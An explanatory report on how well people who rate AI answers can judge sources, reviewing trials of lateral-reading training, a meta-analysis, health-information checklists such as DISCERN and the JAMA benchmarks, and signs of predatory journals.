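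If many raters distrust every unfamiliar source, a reward model trained on their ratings could learn to score answers citing such sources lower. An answer citing the cottage firm, which has guest reviews and a listing on every map, might then score higher than one citing the keeper's log.

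## Can people be trained to check sources, and does the training last?

AI developers could train their raters to check sources the way fact-checkers do. Trials with students and the general public suggest that such training helps somewhat on average. It is better at getting people to leave a page and search than at helping them reach the right verdict, and there is little evidence that the improvement lasts.

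### Lessons for high-school students

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) tested six one-hour lessons based on the method that Wineburg and McGrew had seen fact-checkers use. High-school teachers in an urban school district taught the lessons over three months in a required government course. The trial was cluster-randomized, meaning that classrooms rather than individual students were randomly assigned to receive the lessons. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, it was the first randomized experiment on this curriculum in an urban school district.

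In one lesson, the teacher judges two sources from the page alone, and then students look them up. The Against Malaria Foundation's website has a plain design, a .com address and prominent requests for money, but a search shows that it is a respected charity. A doctor's Twitter account with over 280,000 followers looks more authoritative, but the US Food and Drug Administration had warned him three times about illegal claims for his products. The lesson therefore gives students practice in accepting good sources that look poor, as well as in rejecting bad ones.

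Students who received the lessons improved significantly at judging credibility, according to the Wineburg team's own summary. "Significantly" here means that the gain was probably not due to chance, not necessarily that it was large.

Students could have improved on four of the test's six tasks just by becoming more suspicious of everything, because each of those tasks showed them a single source that deserved distrust, such as an anonymous photo or a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies. The other two tasks asked students to choose the better of two sources, so general suspicion would not have helped.

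An earlier pilot with 441 students had no control group, but after reading the students' answers and talking to their teachers, Wineburg and colleagues decided to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading. A developer writing instructions for raters might want to do the same.

### Two college courses

*Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) studied 230 first-year students in a civics course at an American university. Four instructors each taught at least one class with lessons in lateral reading and at least one without, so differences between teachers are less likely to explain the results. The two groups of students also had almost identical scores before the lessons.

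The 136 students in the first group spent six class sessions on the method and had three homework assignments. About two weeks after the last session, both groups judged four items and explained their reasoning. To get full marks on an item, a student had to search beyond the page and reach the right conclusion. These are the shares who did:

| Item | With lessons | Without lessons |
|---|---|---|
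| News story | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Science or medical article | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Post or video from an advocacy or industry group | 14.2% | 1.2% |

The lessons clearly made a difference, but 39% of the students who took them did not get full marks on any item. The marking also favoured the method taught, because a student who reached the right verdict without searching could get at most two of the four points. The scores in the table therefore reflect both how well students judged sources and whether they used lateral reading.

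Students who got full marks at least once had attempted slightly more homework than the others (an average of 2.23 assignments, compared with 1.81). Practice may have helped them, or they may have been more diligent.

Brodsky and colleagues also asked students how often they checked information in these ways. Before the lessons, the average answer was between "sometimes" and "often", but hardly anyone checked in these ways on the test. The students who later succeeded had not reported more checking than the others. Asking raters whether they check sources is therefore a poor way to find out.

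The second course was online. In *Lateral reading: College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources in an online course*, Breakstone, Smith, Connors and colleagues (2021) added four one-hour modules to a nutrition class at an American state university. The 87 students who completed the study raised their average score from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The study had no control group, so some of that gain could have come from taking a similar test twice.

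Practice with the test is less likely to explain the change in how students worked. When they were asked to judge a climate website, only three students looked at another site before the modules, and 67 did afterwards. The number who trusted a site because of its .org address or similar features fell from 23 to seven. The modules used nutrition examples, while the tests covered social and political subjects, so students could apply the method to a new topic.

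But only 36 of the 67 students who looked elsewhere correctly questioned the website's credibility. The other 31 either decided it was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason, even though several sources reported that fossil fuel companies had funded it. The modules taught most students to search, but many still needed help interpreting what they found.

### Advice or a bonus?

The college students had little reason to care about getting the answer right. Raters work for money, so a developer could also try paying them for accuracy.

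*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches. The researchers recruited UK residents through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to do short tasks. Each participant saw one Facebook-style post about climate change, COVID-19 or health, and rated how scientifically valid its claims were. Participants could take as long as they liked and search the web.

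Some people first saw a pop-up that advised them to consult other websites and look beyond the first search results. Others could double their £0.70 fee by judging the post correctly. The first experiment, with 2,384 people, used both familiar and unfamiliar sources. The second, with 3,003 people, used only sources that few participants knew. It also added a group that got both the pop-up and the bonus.

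| Group | Correct, mixed sources | Correct, unfamiliar sources | Median time per post, unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 64.6% | 33 s |
| Pop-up | 78.1% | 66.2% | 34 s |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 71.2% | 48 s |
| Both | (not tested) | 72.9% | 58 s |

With unfamiliar sources, the bonus raised the share of correct answers by 6.6 percentage points. The pop-up raised it by only 1.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pop-up did slightly better on a measure that gave more credit for confident correct answers. Chance alone would produce a gain that large about three to five times in 100, depending on the analysis.

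The pop-up got more people to search than the bonus did, but the bonus improved accuracy more. People offered money may have thought harder about the post or read their search results more carefully. People also spent a median of only 11 seconds on the pop-up, so its small effect is weak evidence against the value of six hours of lessons.

In the first experiment, about 20% of participants who had seen the pop-up used both techniques when they did not know the source, compared with 6.7% when the source was generally trusted. Checking unfamiliar sources more often seems a sensible use of a busy rater's time.

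In the second experiment, the bonus cost about £50 for every 100 people who were offered it, because 71 of them earned an extra £0.70. It produced between six and seven more correct answers, at roughly £7.50 each. A bonus also requires someone to know the right answer in advance. A developer could mix in test comparisons with agreed answers and pay bonuses on those, but few would cover niche sources, because hardly anyone has checked such sources.

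### What was left after two weeks

The best evidence on whether training lasts comes from *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), a randomized trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and another learned to search for evidence about specific claims. The researchers measured *discernment*, which is how much more a person trusts credible sources or claims than unreliable ones.

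Both kinds of training improved discernment slightly, but some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, discernment had improved in every group, including the control group, and the researchers could no longer find a clear difference between trained and untrained people.

This result could have occurred even if people remembered what they had learned. The control group may have caught up, perhaps because the first test made people think about which outlets to trust. If the initial gain was small, it would also be hard to detect later, even if most of it remained. But a developer who pays for training wants trained raters to do better than untrained ones, and this trial did not show that they did after two weeks.

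On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones. Suppose people rate their trust in good sources at 70 out of 100 and in bad sources at 40, a discernment of 30 points. Discernment would rise to 35 whether trust in bad sources fell to 35 or trust in good sources rose to 75. But if a developer's raters are already too suspicious of niche sources, teaching them to search for the claim might be more useful, because it would make them less likely to reject good sources.

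The trial found no evidence that either method backfired. Aslett and colleagues had found that prompting people to search could make them more likely to believe false articles, but had not taught them how to search. Teaching people a method may avoid that problem, though the two studies also differed in their participants and materials.

The civics students were still well ahead of their classmates about two weeks after their last session. They had received far more teaching and practice than an 11-second pop-up provides, and the effects of longer training may last longer. But neither Brodsky and colleagues nor Breakstone and colleagues tested their students again later, so nobody knows whether the gains lasted through the summer.

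### The average of 64 studies

Fendt and colleagues combined 246 effects from 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants. The training ranged from short prompts to courses lasting months, with a median length of 90 minutes. Some of it taught lateral reading, and the rest taught people to examine a document's source, compare several documents or think like historians.

The average effect was g = 0.42, meaning that trained people scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than untrained people. A more intuitive way to express this is the chance that a randomly chosen trained person does better than a randomly chosen untrained one. If scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then

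chance = Φ(g / √2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The √2 is there because the difference between two people's scores varies more than one person's score does. With no effect, the chance is 50%.

| What the studies measured | g | Chance that the trained person does better |
|---|---|---|
| Judging credibility | 0.29 | 58% |
| Reasoning about sources | 0.42 | 62% |
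| Searching | 0.51 | 64% |
| Knowledge about sources | 0.52 | 64% |
| All outcomes, lateral-reading training only | 0.55 | 65% |

A rater's job is closest to the first row. If 100 trained people were each paired with an untrained person, the trained person would judge credibility better in about 58 of the pairs, compared with 50 if the training did nothing. This doesn't mean that trained people judge 58% of sources correctly.

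Fendt and colleagues found that training had significantly larger effects on searching and on knowledge about sources than on credibility judgments, although they write in their discussion that it was about equally effective for all four outcomes. Similarly, many more of the nutrition students learned to search than learned to reach the right verdict.

### How much results vary

The average effect is 0.42, but the effect of an individual course may be much larger or smaller. The *confidence interval*, which shows how precisely the researchers know the average, is fairly narrow, from 0.35 to 0.49. The 95% *prediction interval*, which shows where the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall, runs from −0.33 to 1.17.

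The prediction interval is wider because the true effects differ. Fendt and colleagues estimate that these effects have a variance of 0.14, or a standard deviation of about 0.37. The interval extends roughly two standard deviations on either side of 0.42. More studies like these would make the average more precise but would not make a new course's effect much easier to predict.

A trained person would outperform an untrained one only 41% of the time at the bottom of that interval, and 80% of the time at the top. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about one in eight would be negative. The interval for credibility judgments alone is narrower, from −0.28 to 0.87, but it still includes harmful effects. The average course works, but a particular course may not, so a developer should test it on its own raters.

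### Is lateral reading the best thing to teach?

Fendt and colleagues conclude that lateral reading worked considerably better than the other methods. It averaged 0.55, compared with 0.42 for historical thinking, 0.41 for sourcing and 0.35 for working with multiple documents.

The evidence that lateral reading differs from the other three methods is weak. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, but Fendt and colleagues used a threshold of 10% to reduce the risk of missing real effects. At that threshold, lateral reading differed significantly from the other three methods combined (p = 0.093) and from multiple documents (p = 0.067), but neither difference is significant at 5%. Lateral reading did not differ significantly from sourcing or historical thinking even at 10%.

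The estimated advantage over the other methods combined is 0.18, with a standard error of 0.11. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.40, so the true advantage could be substantial or zero.

The studies may also have used different tests. A study of lateral reading is likely to measure whether people leave the page and search, and training in general had larger effects on searching than on credibility judgments. Fendt and colleagues analysed the training method and the outcome separately, so their results can't show how much of lateral reading's advantage comes from the choice of test.

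Lateral reading is still a reasonable method to teach raters, because it was designed for unfamiliar websites and fact-checkers use it successfully. But the meta-analysis doesn't give strong grounds for preferring it to a good course in sourcing.

### Are disappointing results missing?

If researchers or journals tend to leave out studies in which training failed, the average effect in the published studies will be too high. Fendt and colleagues say that such publication bias is unlikely in this field. One common sign of it is that small studies report unusually large effects, because small studies with weak results go unpublished. Most of the team's tests did not find this pattern, although one method lowered the average from 0.42 to 0.36, or from a 62% chance to 60%.

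But another of their checks, a *z-curve*, suggests the opposite. It uses the strength of the significant results to estimate how often studies like these should find a significant effect. The estimate was 16% (95% confidence interval 6% to 32%), yet 51% of the reported effects were significant.

In the meta-analysis, 51 of every 100 results are significant. If only 16% of analyses produce a significant result, researchers would need to run about 319 to get those 51, so more than 200 would be missing. Even at 32%, the most favourable end of the interval, about 59 would be missing. The missing results could be unpublished studies, or outcomes that researchers measured but left out because they weren't significant.

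Fendt and colleagues list the z-curve among the checks that showed no sign of bias, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The 16% estimate is uncertain, and its interval is probably too narrow because many of the effects come from the same studies. But a gap this large is a reason to suspect that the average is too high.

The estimate did not fall when the researchers accounted for differences between groups before training, which they could do for 108 effects. The average among those effects was 0.54. The evidence still favours a positive average effect, but the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

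### Would training change what raters choose?

None of these trials trained people to rate AI answers. Of the 64 studies in the meta-analysis, 59 took place in schools or universities. Panizza and colleagues came closest by testing paid online workers, but each person judged only one post. A rater may judge hundreds of answers, and someone who searches carefully during a test may stop if searching slows down their work.

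Education may matter too. Fendt and colleagues found the largest gains among university graduates (0.78), while people who had qualified for university but not attended it gained 0.20. Most of WebGPT's raters had degrees, so training might work well for similar raters, but the figure for graduates rests on only six effects.

The researchers could also establish the correct answers to the tests, because someone had already reported on the climate website's funding and traced the source of the photos. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether trained raters would treat the Port Ansel keeper's log fairly when a search finds nothing about it.

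A typical gain from training might reduce a reward model's preference for a poor answer without reversing it. As a rough calculation, suppose 70% of raters prefer the poor answer because it links to a page with an impressive logo, and raters' leanings between the two answers follow a normal distribution. If training moved every rater 0.29 standard deviations towards the sound answer, about 59% would still prefer the poor one. The poor answer's lead in the reward model would fall from 0.85 points to about 0.37.

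Lateral-reading training produces an average gain of 0.55, which would reduce the share to about 49% and make the two answers roughly equal. This assumes that the whole gain carries over to choosing between answers, which no trial has tested, and that it lasts until raters do the work.

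## Do checklists for rating information quality work?

A course in source checking takes hours, and its effect on a particular group of raters is hard to predict. A checklist takes less work, because the developer writes one list of questions, which every rater answers about every source. Doctors and librarians have used such lists since the 1990s. Raters often agree fairly well on the scores, but a high score is weak evidence that a page is accurate. A dishonest publisher can earn most of the points with little effort.

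### Four common instruments

Many American college libraries teach the CRAAP test, which the librarian Sarah Blakeslee published in 2004. Its name stands for five headings:

- **Currency:** when did someone write or update the page?
- **Relevance:** does it fit the reader's question?
- **Authority:** who is the author or publisher, and what are their qualifications?
- **Accuracy:** is there evidence for the claims, and can the reader verify them?
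- **Purpose:** does the page exist to inform, sell or persuade?

DISCERN is a checklist for rating information about medical treatments. The UK's National Health Service and the British Library developed it in 1996 and 1997 for paper leaflets, according to *Evaluating the Quality of Health Information in a Changing Digital Ecosystem*, but researchers now also use it for websites and AI answers. A rater scores each of 15 items from 1 to 5, then gives the text an overall score. *The Use of Quality Benchmarking in Assessing Web Resources* lists eight items about the publication: whether it states its aims, achieves them, is relevant, identifies its sources, dates its information, is balanced, lists further sources and mentions areas of uncertainty. The other seven are about the treatment: whether the text explains how the treatment works, its benefits, its risks, what happens without it, how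 it affects quality of life and whether there are alternatives, and whether the text helps patients share in the decision.

In 1997, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a much shorter list, now known as the JAMA benchmarks. A page gets one point each for naming its author, citing its sources, giving a date, and disclosing its owner and any conflicts of interest.

From 1996, the Health On the Net Foundation in Geneva offered a certificate, the HONcode, to health websites that followed eight principles. These covered qualified authorship, respect for the doctor's role, privacy, attribution, evidence for claims, contact details, funding and advertising. *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'* (Cherian, 2023) quotes a notice on the foundation's website saying that it would close permanently on December 15, 2022. The Australasian Menopause Society's *HON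 Affiliation* page reports the closure but still offers the society's last certificate for download. A visitor who finds an old HONcode logo on a site that doesn't mention the closure can no longer ask the foundation whether the logo is genuine or whether anyone has checked the site recently.

### Do different raters give the same scores?

A valid checklist has to pass three tests. Different raters should give the same page similar scores. The scores should correlate with something researchers measure separately, such as factual accuracy. And an unreliable publisher should not be able to get a high score just by copying what good publishers do.

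The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of pages on which two raters give the same answer, but it can be misleading. Suppose two raters check whether each of 100 websites makes its sources clear:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Rater A: no** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 websites. But each rater says "yes" 80% of the time, so even if they answered at random in those proportions, they would both say "yes" to 64% of the websites and "no" to 4%, and would agree 68% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

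κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each rater had said "yes" to half of the websites, 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

Published agreement figures for DISCERN and the JAMA benchmarks are mostly higher than 0.38. In *Assessing the quality of online resources for vascular neurosurgery* (Garber, Kräutler and colleagues, 2026), a medical student and a trainee neurosurgeon scored 355 websites. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical scores, was 0.82 for DISCERN and 0.79 for JAMA. *Transjugular intrahepatic portosystemic shunt (TIPS) procedure*, a study of websites about a liver operation, reported kappas of 0.73 and 0.85.

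Agreement is less consistent across translations. *Translating and Adapting the DISCERN Instrument Into a Simplified Chinese Version* reports a kappa of 0.53 for its own version and cites 0.53 for a Japanese version, 0.59 for a German study and 0.85 for a Brazilian one. The three lowest figures came from ratings by experts or health educators, so medical knowledge doesn't guarantee agreement.

Raters agree closely on the JAMA benchmarks because they only have to check whether a name or date is present. Two careful raters will therefore both give a point for a named author, even if the author is invented.

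### Do higher scores mean more accurate pages?

Two studies of depression websites reached different conclusions about the JAMA benchmarks and DISCERN. *Quality of web based information on treatment of depression* (Griffiths and Christensen, 2000) compared 21 popular sites with treatment guidelines and found no correlation between content quality and JAMA benchmark scores.

DISCERN did better in *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers* (Griffiths and Christensen, 2005), which counted how many of 20 guideline statements each of 24 sites correctly endorsed. DISCERN scores had a correlation with that count of 0.80 when health professionals used the instrument and 0.62 when consumers did, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The consumers' scores therefore accounted for about 38% of the variation in the count (0.62 squared). PageRank, which Google calculated from the links between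 pages without anyone reading the sites, correlated with the count almost as well as the consumers' scores did, at 0.59.

Some DISCERN items were more useful than others. Consumers' ratings on the relevance item, which includes whether the treatment advice is realistic, had a correlation of 0.68 with the guideline count. Their ratings of whether the information is clearly dated had a correlation of only 0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

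These results probably overstate how well DISCERN works. Only three consumers took part, and all were employed as research assistants and had the instrument's handbook. The guideline count also measures how much correct advice a site includes, while DISCERN gives points for covering risks, benefits and alternatives, so a thorough site will tend to do well on both even if it contains a dangerous mistake.

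*Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective* (2008) tested whether 15 common quality criteria could identify web pages that contain errors. Two clinicians checked 343 pages about breast cancer and found 41 inaccurate statements on 18 of them. None of the criteria reliably identified those pages, alone or in combination. The number of criteria a page met explained only 1.6% of the variation in whether it contained an error. The page's subject was a far better predictor, since the odds of an error were 15.6 times as high on pages that covered complementary and alternative medicine. With only 18 inaccurate pages, the study could have missed a modest benefit from some of the criteria, but it gives little support for using them to detect errors.

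Some evidence does support checklists. In *Quality and accuracy of breast cancer information on the World Wide Web* (2001), none of the 16 sites that met all four quality criteria contained inaccurate medical information. But if errors were as rare as in the 2008 study, 16 randomly chosen pages would all be error-free about 42% of the time.

Kunst, Groot and colleagues also found only a slight to moderate relationship between credibility features and accuracy across 121 websites on five health topics (*Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, 2002). They checked whether each site identified its source, gave a date and graded the strength of its evidence. The source item could hardly separate good sites from bad ones, because 93% of the sites passed it. Only 18% graded their evidence.

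A low score on a credibility checklist is not good evidence that a source contains errors. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites*, no site met all the credibility criteria, yet none contradicted any of the facts on the researchers' accuracy checklist, though many left some of them out.

Recent studies mostly use these instruments without testing them against accuracy. Garber's team says that neither DISCERN nor the JAMA benchmarks measure clinical accuracy. In that study, university hospitals and clinics had a median JAMA score of 2 out of 4, while medical news sites had 3. News sites routinely print a byline and a date, so their higher score doesn't necessarily mean that their medical information is better.

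### Scoring AI answers

*Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same instruments to AI answers. In July 2026, the researchers asked four chatbots 17 questions about primary aldosteronism, a hormonal cause of high blood pressure. Two raters with medical backgrounds practised on about a tenth of the answers, then scored all 68. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.92 for both DISCERN and the JAMA benchmarks. The DISCERN figure uses a version of kappa that counts small differences in score as partial agreement.

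| Chatbot | Median DISCERN, all 17 questions | Median DISCERN, two treatment questions | Median JAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 43 | 48.5 | 1 |
| Perplexity | 42 | 53 | 1 |
| Gemini | 36 | 51 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 49 | 0 |

Copilot ranked first on the full set of questions but last on the two that DISCERN was designed for. DISCERN has no "not applicable" option, so an answer about diagnosis got the lowest score on any treatment item it did not address. Two questions are too few to rank the chatbots, but the difference shows that an answer can lose points on a checklist for omitting something nobody asked about.

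The JAMA scores partly reflect how each product displays its sources. Chen and colleagues suggest that visible links can raise the scores, and they warn that the benchmarks don't test whether a link works or whether the cited page supports the claim. Their study did not check the answers' factual accuracy.

Other researchers describe DISCERN more generously. *Large language models and child mortality* reports its DISCERN results under the heading "Reliability and accuracy" and notes that non-experts can use the instrument without outside resources. But a non-expert who looks nothing up is unlikely to catch an unfamiliar false statement. *Cannabis for pain*, a survey of online patient information, states that DISCERN can't be used to judge scientific accuracy.

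### How checklist habits misled college students

In *Educating for Misunderstanding* (2020), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues argue that the advice schools give about websites can make students easier to deceive. They tested 263 students at a large state university on the US East Coast. School Library Journal's *Enough with the CRAAP* (2020) describes the two tasks the students were given.

In one task, students judged a news story from the *Seattle Tribune*, a satirical website. Two-thirds did not recognise it as satire, although the site carried a disclaimer that all its articles were fictional. The few who left the article to look into the website found the disclaimer. A checklist that sends readers to the "About" page could have helped.

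The other task used minimumwage.com, a public relations firm's site that passes many checklists and has a deceptive "About" page. Eighty-five percent of students never looked beyond the site, and only seven of 138 connected it to the firm. Forty-five percent sensibly rejected the site, but for irrelevant reasons, such as its domain ending, that would also lead them to reject good sites.

The students' reasoning matched the guidelines on many college websites, which tell readers to look at domain endings, "About" pages and links to respected sources. The study shows that common checklist questions failed on these sites. But it did not compare students who had learned a checklist with students who had not, so it does not show that checklists caused the students' mistakes. People with no training also rely on a site's appearance.

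*Measuring what matters* gives a similar example, the website of Friends of Science. The group denies human responsibility for climate change, yet its site has a .org address, refers to scientific studies and lists staff with advanced degrees. Before they had lessons in lateral reading, only eight of 109 ninth-graders tried to find out who was behind the site, and more than half gave at least two superficial reasons for their verdict. Checklists encourage this kind of judgment when they add up points for separate features, even though such features often appear together.

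### Replacing features with actions

Some librarians had objected to checklists much earlier. In his 2004 article "Chucking the Checklist", the librarian Marc Meola argued that checklists encourage students to evaluate websites mechanically. He wanted students to start with material that editors or other experts had reviewed, compare sources with each other, and corroborate what they found.

Mike Caulfield, an American specialist in digital literacy, turned a similar idea into short instructions. His 2017 version had four moves: check whether someone has already investigated the claim, go back to its original source, read what others say about that source, and start again if the search goes nowhere. He later reorganised the advice as SIFT. A rater who finds an AI answer citing the invented supplement company's page on "tidal cell therapy" could apply it like this:

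1. **Stop.** Notice that the site is unfamiliar before reading its arguments.
2. **Investigate the source.** Search for the company's name and find out what it sells.
3. **Find better coverage.** Look up the illness on the site of a recognised medical body.
4. **Trace the claim.** Open the study that the page cites and see whether it tested this treatment.

SIFT is also a list, but the rater usually leaves the page for its last three steps. The closest evidence for SIFT comes from trials of lateral reading, which is a large part of it. Those trials found modest average gains.

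A traditional checklist can also include checks that go beyond the source itself. Upstate Medical University's *Quality of Online Health Information* tells readers to look up the author and check their qualifications. A checklist in a Lumen Learning health course asks whether another source can verify the information, but it also asks about spelling mistakes and footnotes. CRAAP's headings on authority and accuracy leave room for such a search. The critics' examples are therefore evidence against particular questions more than against checklists in general. A busy rater may still answer the quick questions and skip the search, especially if every item carries the same weight.

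### Who controls the answer?

The New England Skeptical Society (2008), commenting on the 2008 breast cancer study, predicted that website authors would learn to satisfy any list of quality signs. The supplement company could now paste DISCERN's 15 items into a chatbot and ask for a page that covers them all, including some modest risks and a paragraph on uncertainty. The page could score well even if the treatment did nothing.

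Whether an item resists this depends on how much control the publisher has over the answer:

| Item | What a deceiver needs to pass it |
|---|---|
| Does the page have an author's name, a date, references and a disclaimer? | A few minutes |
| Does the page discuss risks, alternatives and uncertainty? | A fluent text, which a language model can write |
| Do the references exist and support the claims? | Real studies that reached the right conclusion |
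| Do independent sources confirm the author's expertise? | A real record, or fake profiles on several sites |
| Do independent sources support the claim? | Other publishers who agree, or a network of sites posing as them |

The items in the first two rows can still help a rater find a thorough page among honest ones. In the 2005 depression study, sites with a disclaimer endorsed an average of 7.0 guideline statements, compared with 1.2 for sites without one. But a site owner can add a disclaimer in a minute without improving the site's advice. The items in the last three rows are harder to fake, but they also take a rater the most time.

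Checklists can also lead raters to misjudge niche sources. Raters using CRAAP would credit the invented Port Ansel Heritage Trust for its recent updates, named authors, references and educational purpose. They would mark down the lighthouse keeper's log from 1926 for its age, although its age is the reason to trust it about that year. A checklist also needs an "unknown" option alongside "yes" and "no", so that raters who find nothing about the keeper can record that without marking the log down.

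## Can readers and researchers recognise a predatory journal?

Most raters can't check the research in a scientific article cited by an AI answer, so they rely on the journal to have checked it. Predatory journals charge authors a fee and then skip or fake the checking. In the most direct test, 60% of university faculty members recognised a predatory journal, although 87% felt confident in their ability to judge journals.

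### What a journal normally does

At an ordinary journal, an editor reads a submitted manuscript and, if it looks promising, sends it to outside experts. These *peer reviewers* look for mistakes and advise the editor to publish it, reject it or ask for changes. They rarely repeat the experiments, so publication means only that a few qualified people read the article and approved it.

Many open-access journals charge authors instead of readers, as *Problems and challenges of predatory journals* explains. This gives publishers a reason to accept every paper. Honest publishers resist because a reputation for poor work would drive good authors away, but predatory ones take the fee and do little else. "They just take the PDF and post it on their website," says the computer scientist Daniel Acuña in the University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals*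 (2025). Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, coined the term "predatory" for such journals around 2010.

Predatory journals can harm readers as well as authors. Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey (2019), in *Predatory journals*, describe a woman they call Jane, who had run out of standard treatments for breast cancer. Her alternative-medicine practitioner showed her an article about vitamin infusions, which gave them both hope. Her son-in-law, one of the comment's 35 authors, saw that it came from a predatory journal.

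### A definition without peer review

Grudniewicz and her co-authors also give a definition that researchers, publishers, funders, librarians and patient representatives from ten countries agreed on after meeting in Ottawa. It describes predatory journals and publishers as "entities that prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship" and lists four characteristics: false or misleading information, departures from good editorial practice, a lack of transparency, and aggressive, indiscriminate requests for articles. The definition joins these with "and/or", so a journal can qualify without showing all four.

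The group left the quality of peer review out of its definition, although these journals often have negligent review. Outsiders can't assess it, because many legitimate journals also keep their reviewers' comments private. The group also left out intent to deceive, partly because it is hard to prove. An honest journal with little money can look as bad as a dishonest one. Anyone applying the definition therefore judges how a journal presents itself and has to infer how it handles manuscripts.

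The information a journal gives about its review process may still help readers judge it. Wicherts (2016), in *Peer Review Quality and Transparency of the Peer-Review Process*, asked 231 authors to rate how transparent the review process was at the 92 subscription journals that had published their work. Journals with higher ratings tended to have better peer review but not a higher impact factor, which measures how often other articles cite a journal.

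### A fake paper for 304 publishers

One way to test whether a journal reviews its submissions is to send it a paper that no competent reviewer would pass. John Bohannon, a correspondent for *Science*, did this in 2013 with a paper claiming that a molecule slowed the growth of cancer cells. The paper was full of obvious errors, and its authors and their institutions did not exist, according to sciencehabit in *Science Magazine "Sting Operation" Catches Predatory Journals In the Act*.

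Bohannon chose 304 open-access publishers. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) reports that 167 came from the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), an index of journals that meet certain standards, 121 from Beall's list of suspected predatory publishers, and 16 from both. By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, an acceptance rate of 62% among those that reached a decision. Another 29 seemed to be abandoned, and 20 were still considering the paper.

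Even the rejections are weak evidence of careful review. Only 36 journals sent comments that identified the paper's glaring flaws, and 16 of those accepted it anyway, according to infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013). So at most 20 of the 98 rejections followed a review that found the flaws. When reviewers raised serious objections, Bohannon sent back a version with more lichen photos and fancier formatting but the same errors, he explains in an extract in the Columbia Journalism Review.

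A DOAJ listing was no guarantee either. At least 20 of the 157 acceptances must have come from publishers that only the DOAJ listed, because at most 137 could have come from publishers on Beall's list.

Bohannon sent no papers to subscription journals, as Brembs pointed out on his blog the next day. Harnad (2013), in *The Science "Sting"*, argued that only a comparison with subscription journals, perhaps of similar age and impact factor, could show that the problem was specific to open access. He still expected open-access journals to do worse. The sting therefore shows that many open-access journals would accept nonsense, without showing whether subscription journals would reject it.

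### What suspect journals look like

Raters can't submit a test paper, so they have to judge a journal by what it makes public. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals* (Shamseer, Moher and colleagues, 2017) compared the websites of 93 journals from Beall's list with those of 99 open-access and 100 subscription journals presumed legitimate. The last column below gives each feature's likelihood ratio as a warning sign, which is the share of suspect journals with the feature divided by the share of legitimate open-access journals with it. Some rows exclude journals that gave no relevant information.

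| Feature | Suspect | Open access | Subscription | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' link to the journal unverified | 73% | 2% | 1% | 36 |
| Distorted or possibly unauthorised images | 63% | 5% | 1% | 13 |
| Spelling or grammar errors on the home page | 66% | 6% | 3% | 11 |
| Contact address from Gmail, Yahoo or similar | 63% | 10% | 6% | 6 |
| Name similar to another journal's | 55% | 17% | 22% | 3 |
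| No retraction policy | 87% | 56% | 32% | 1.6 |
| Has an ISSN, a periodical's serial number | 98% | 96% | 72% | 1.0 |
| Claims to use peer review | 96% | 100% | 92% | 1.0 |

The claim that matters most, that experts review the articles, is worthless as a cue because nearly every journal makes it.

Shamseer and colleagues turned their results into 13 warning signs. One is a very low fee. The median fee was $100 at the suspect journals and $1,866 at the legitimate open-access ones. But only about a third of the journals in the DOAJ charged any fee in 2015, so a low fee alone is weak evidence that a journal is predatory. The check on editors separated the groups best, but it is not among the 13 signs because deciding whether an editor really works for a journal is subjective.

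The ratios probably overstate how well these signs identify predatory journals. Beall picked the suspect journals using criteria that overlap with the features measured, so the differences partly reflect how he chose them. At least some of the assessors also knew which group a journal belonged to. The data are from 2014 and 2015, and spelling errors may be a weaker sign now that publishers can use a chatbot to correct them.

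Librarians and researchers have turned signs like these into many checklists. Cukier, Helal and colleagues (2020), in *Checklists to detect potential predatory biomedical journals*, found 93, one of which had been published in a potentially predatory journal. The checklists averaged 11 items, and most took less than five minutes to complete. Only two specified how many failed items should count as proof that a journal is predatory, and fewer than half covered the articles the journal had already published. Cukier and colleagues rated three as evidence-based because they met at least three of five criteria, such as gathering data or testing the checklist on users.

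### How well do researchers do?

*Faculty knowledge and attitudes regarding predatory open access journals* (Swanberg, Thielen and Bulgarelli, 2020) tested faculty members at Oakland University in Michigan. Each person chose the broad field in which they felt most comfortable judging journals, then examined the website of a real predatory journal in that field. The researchers had picked journals that looked polished.

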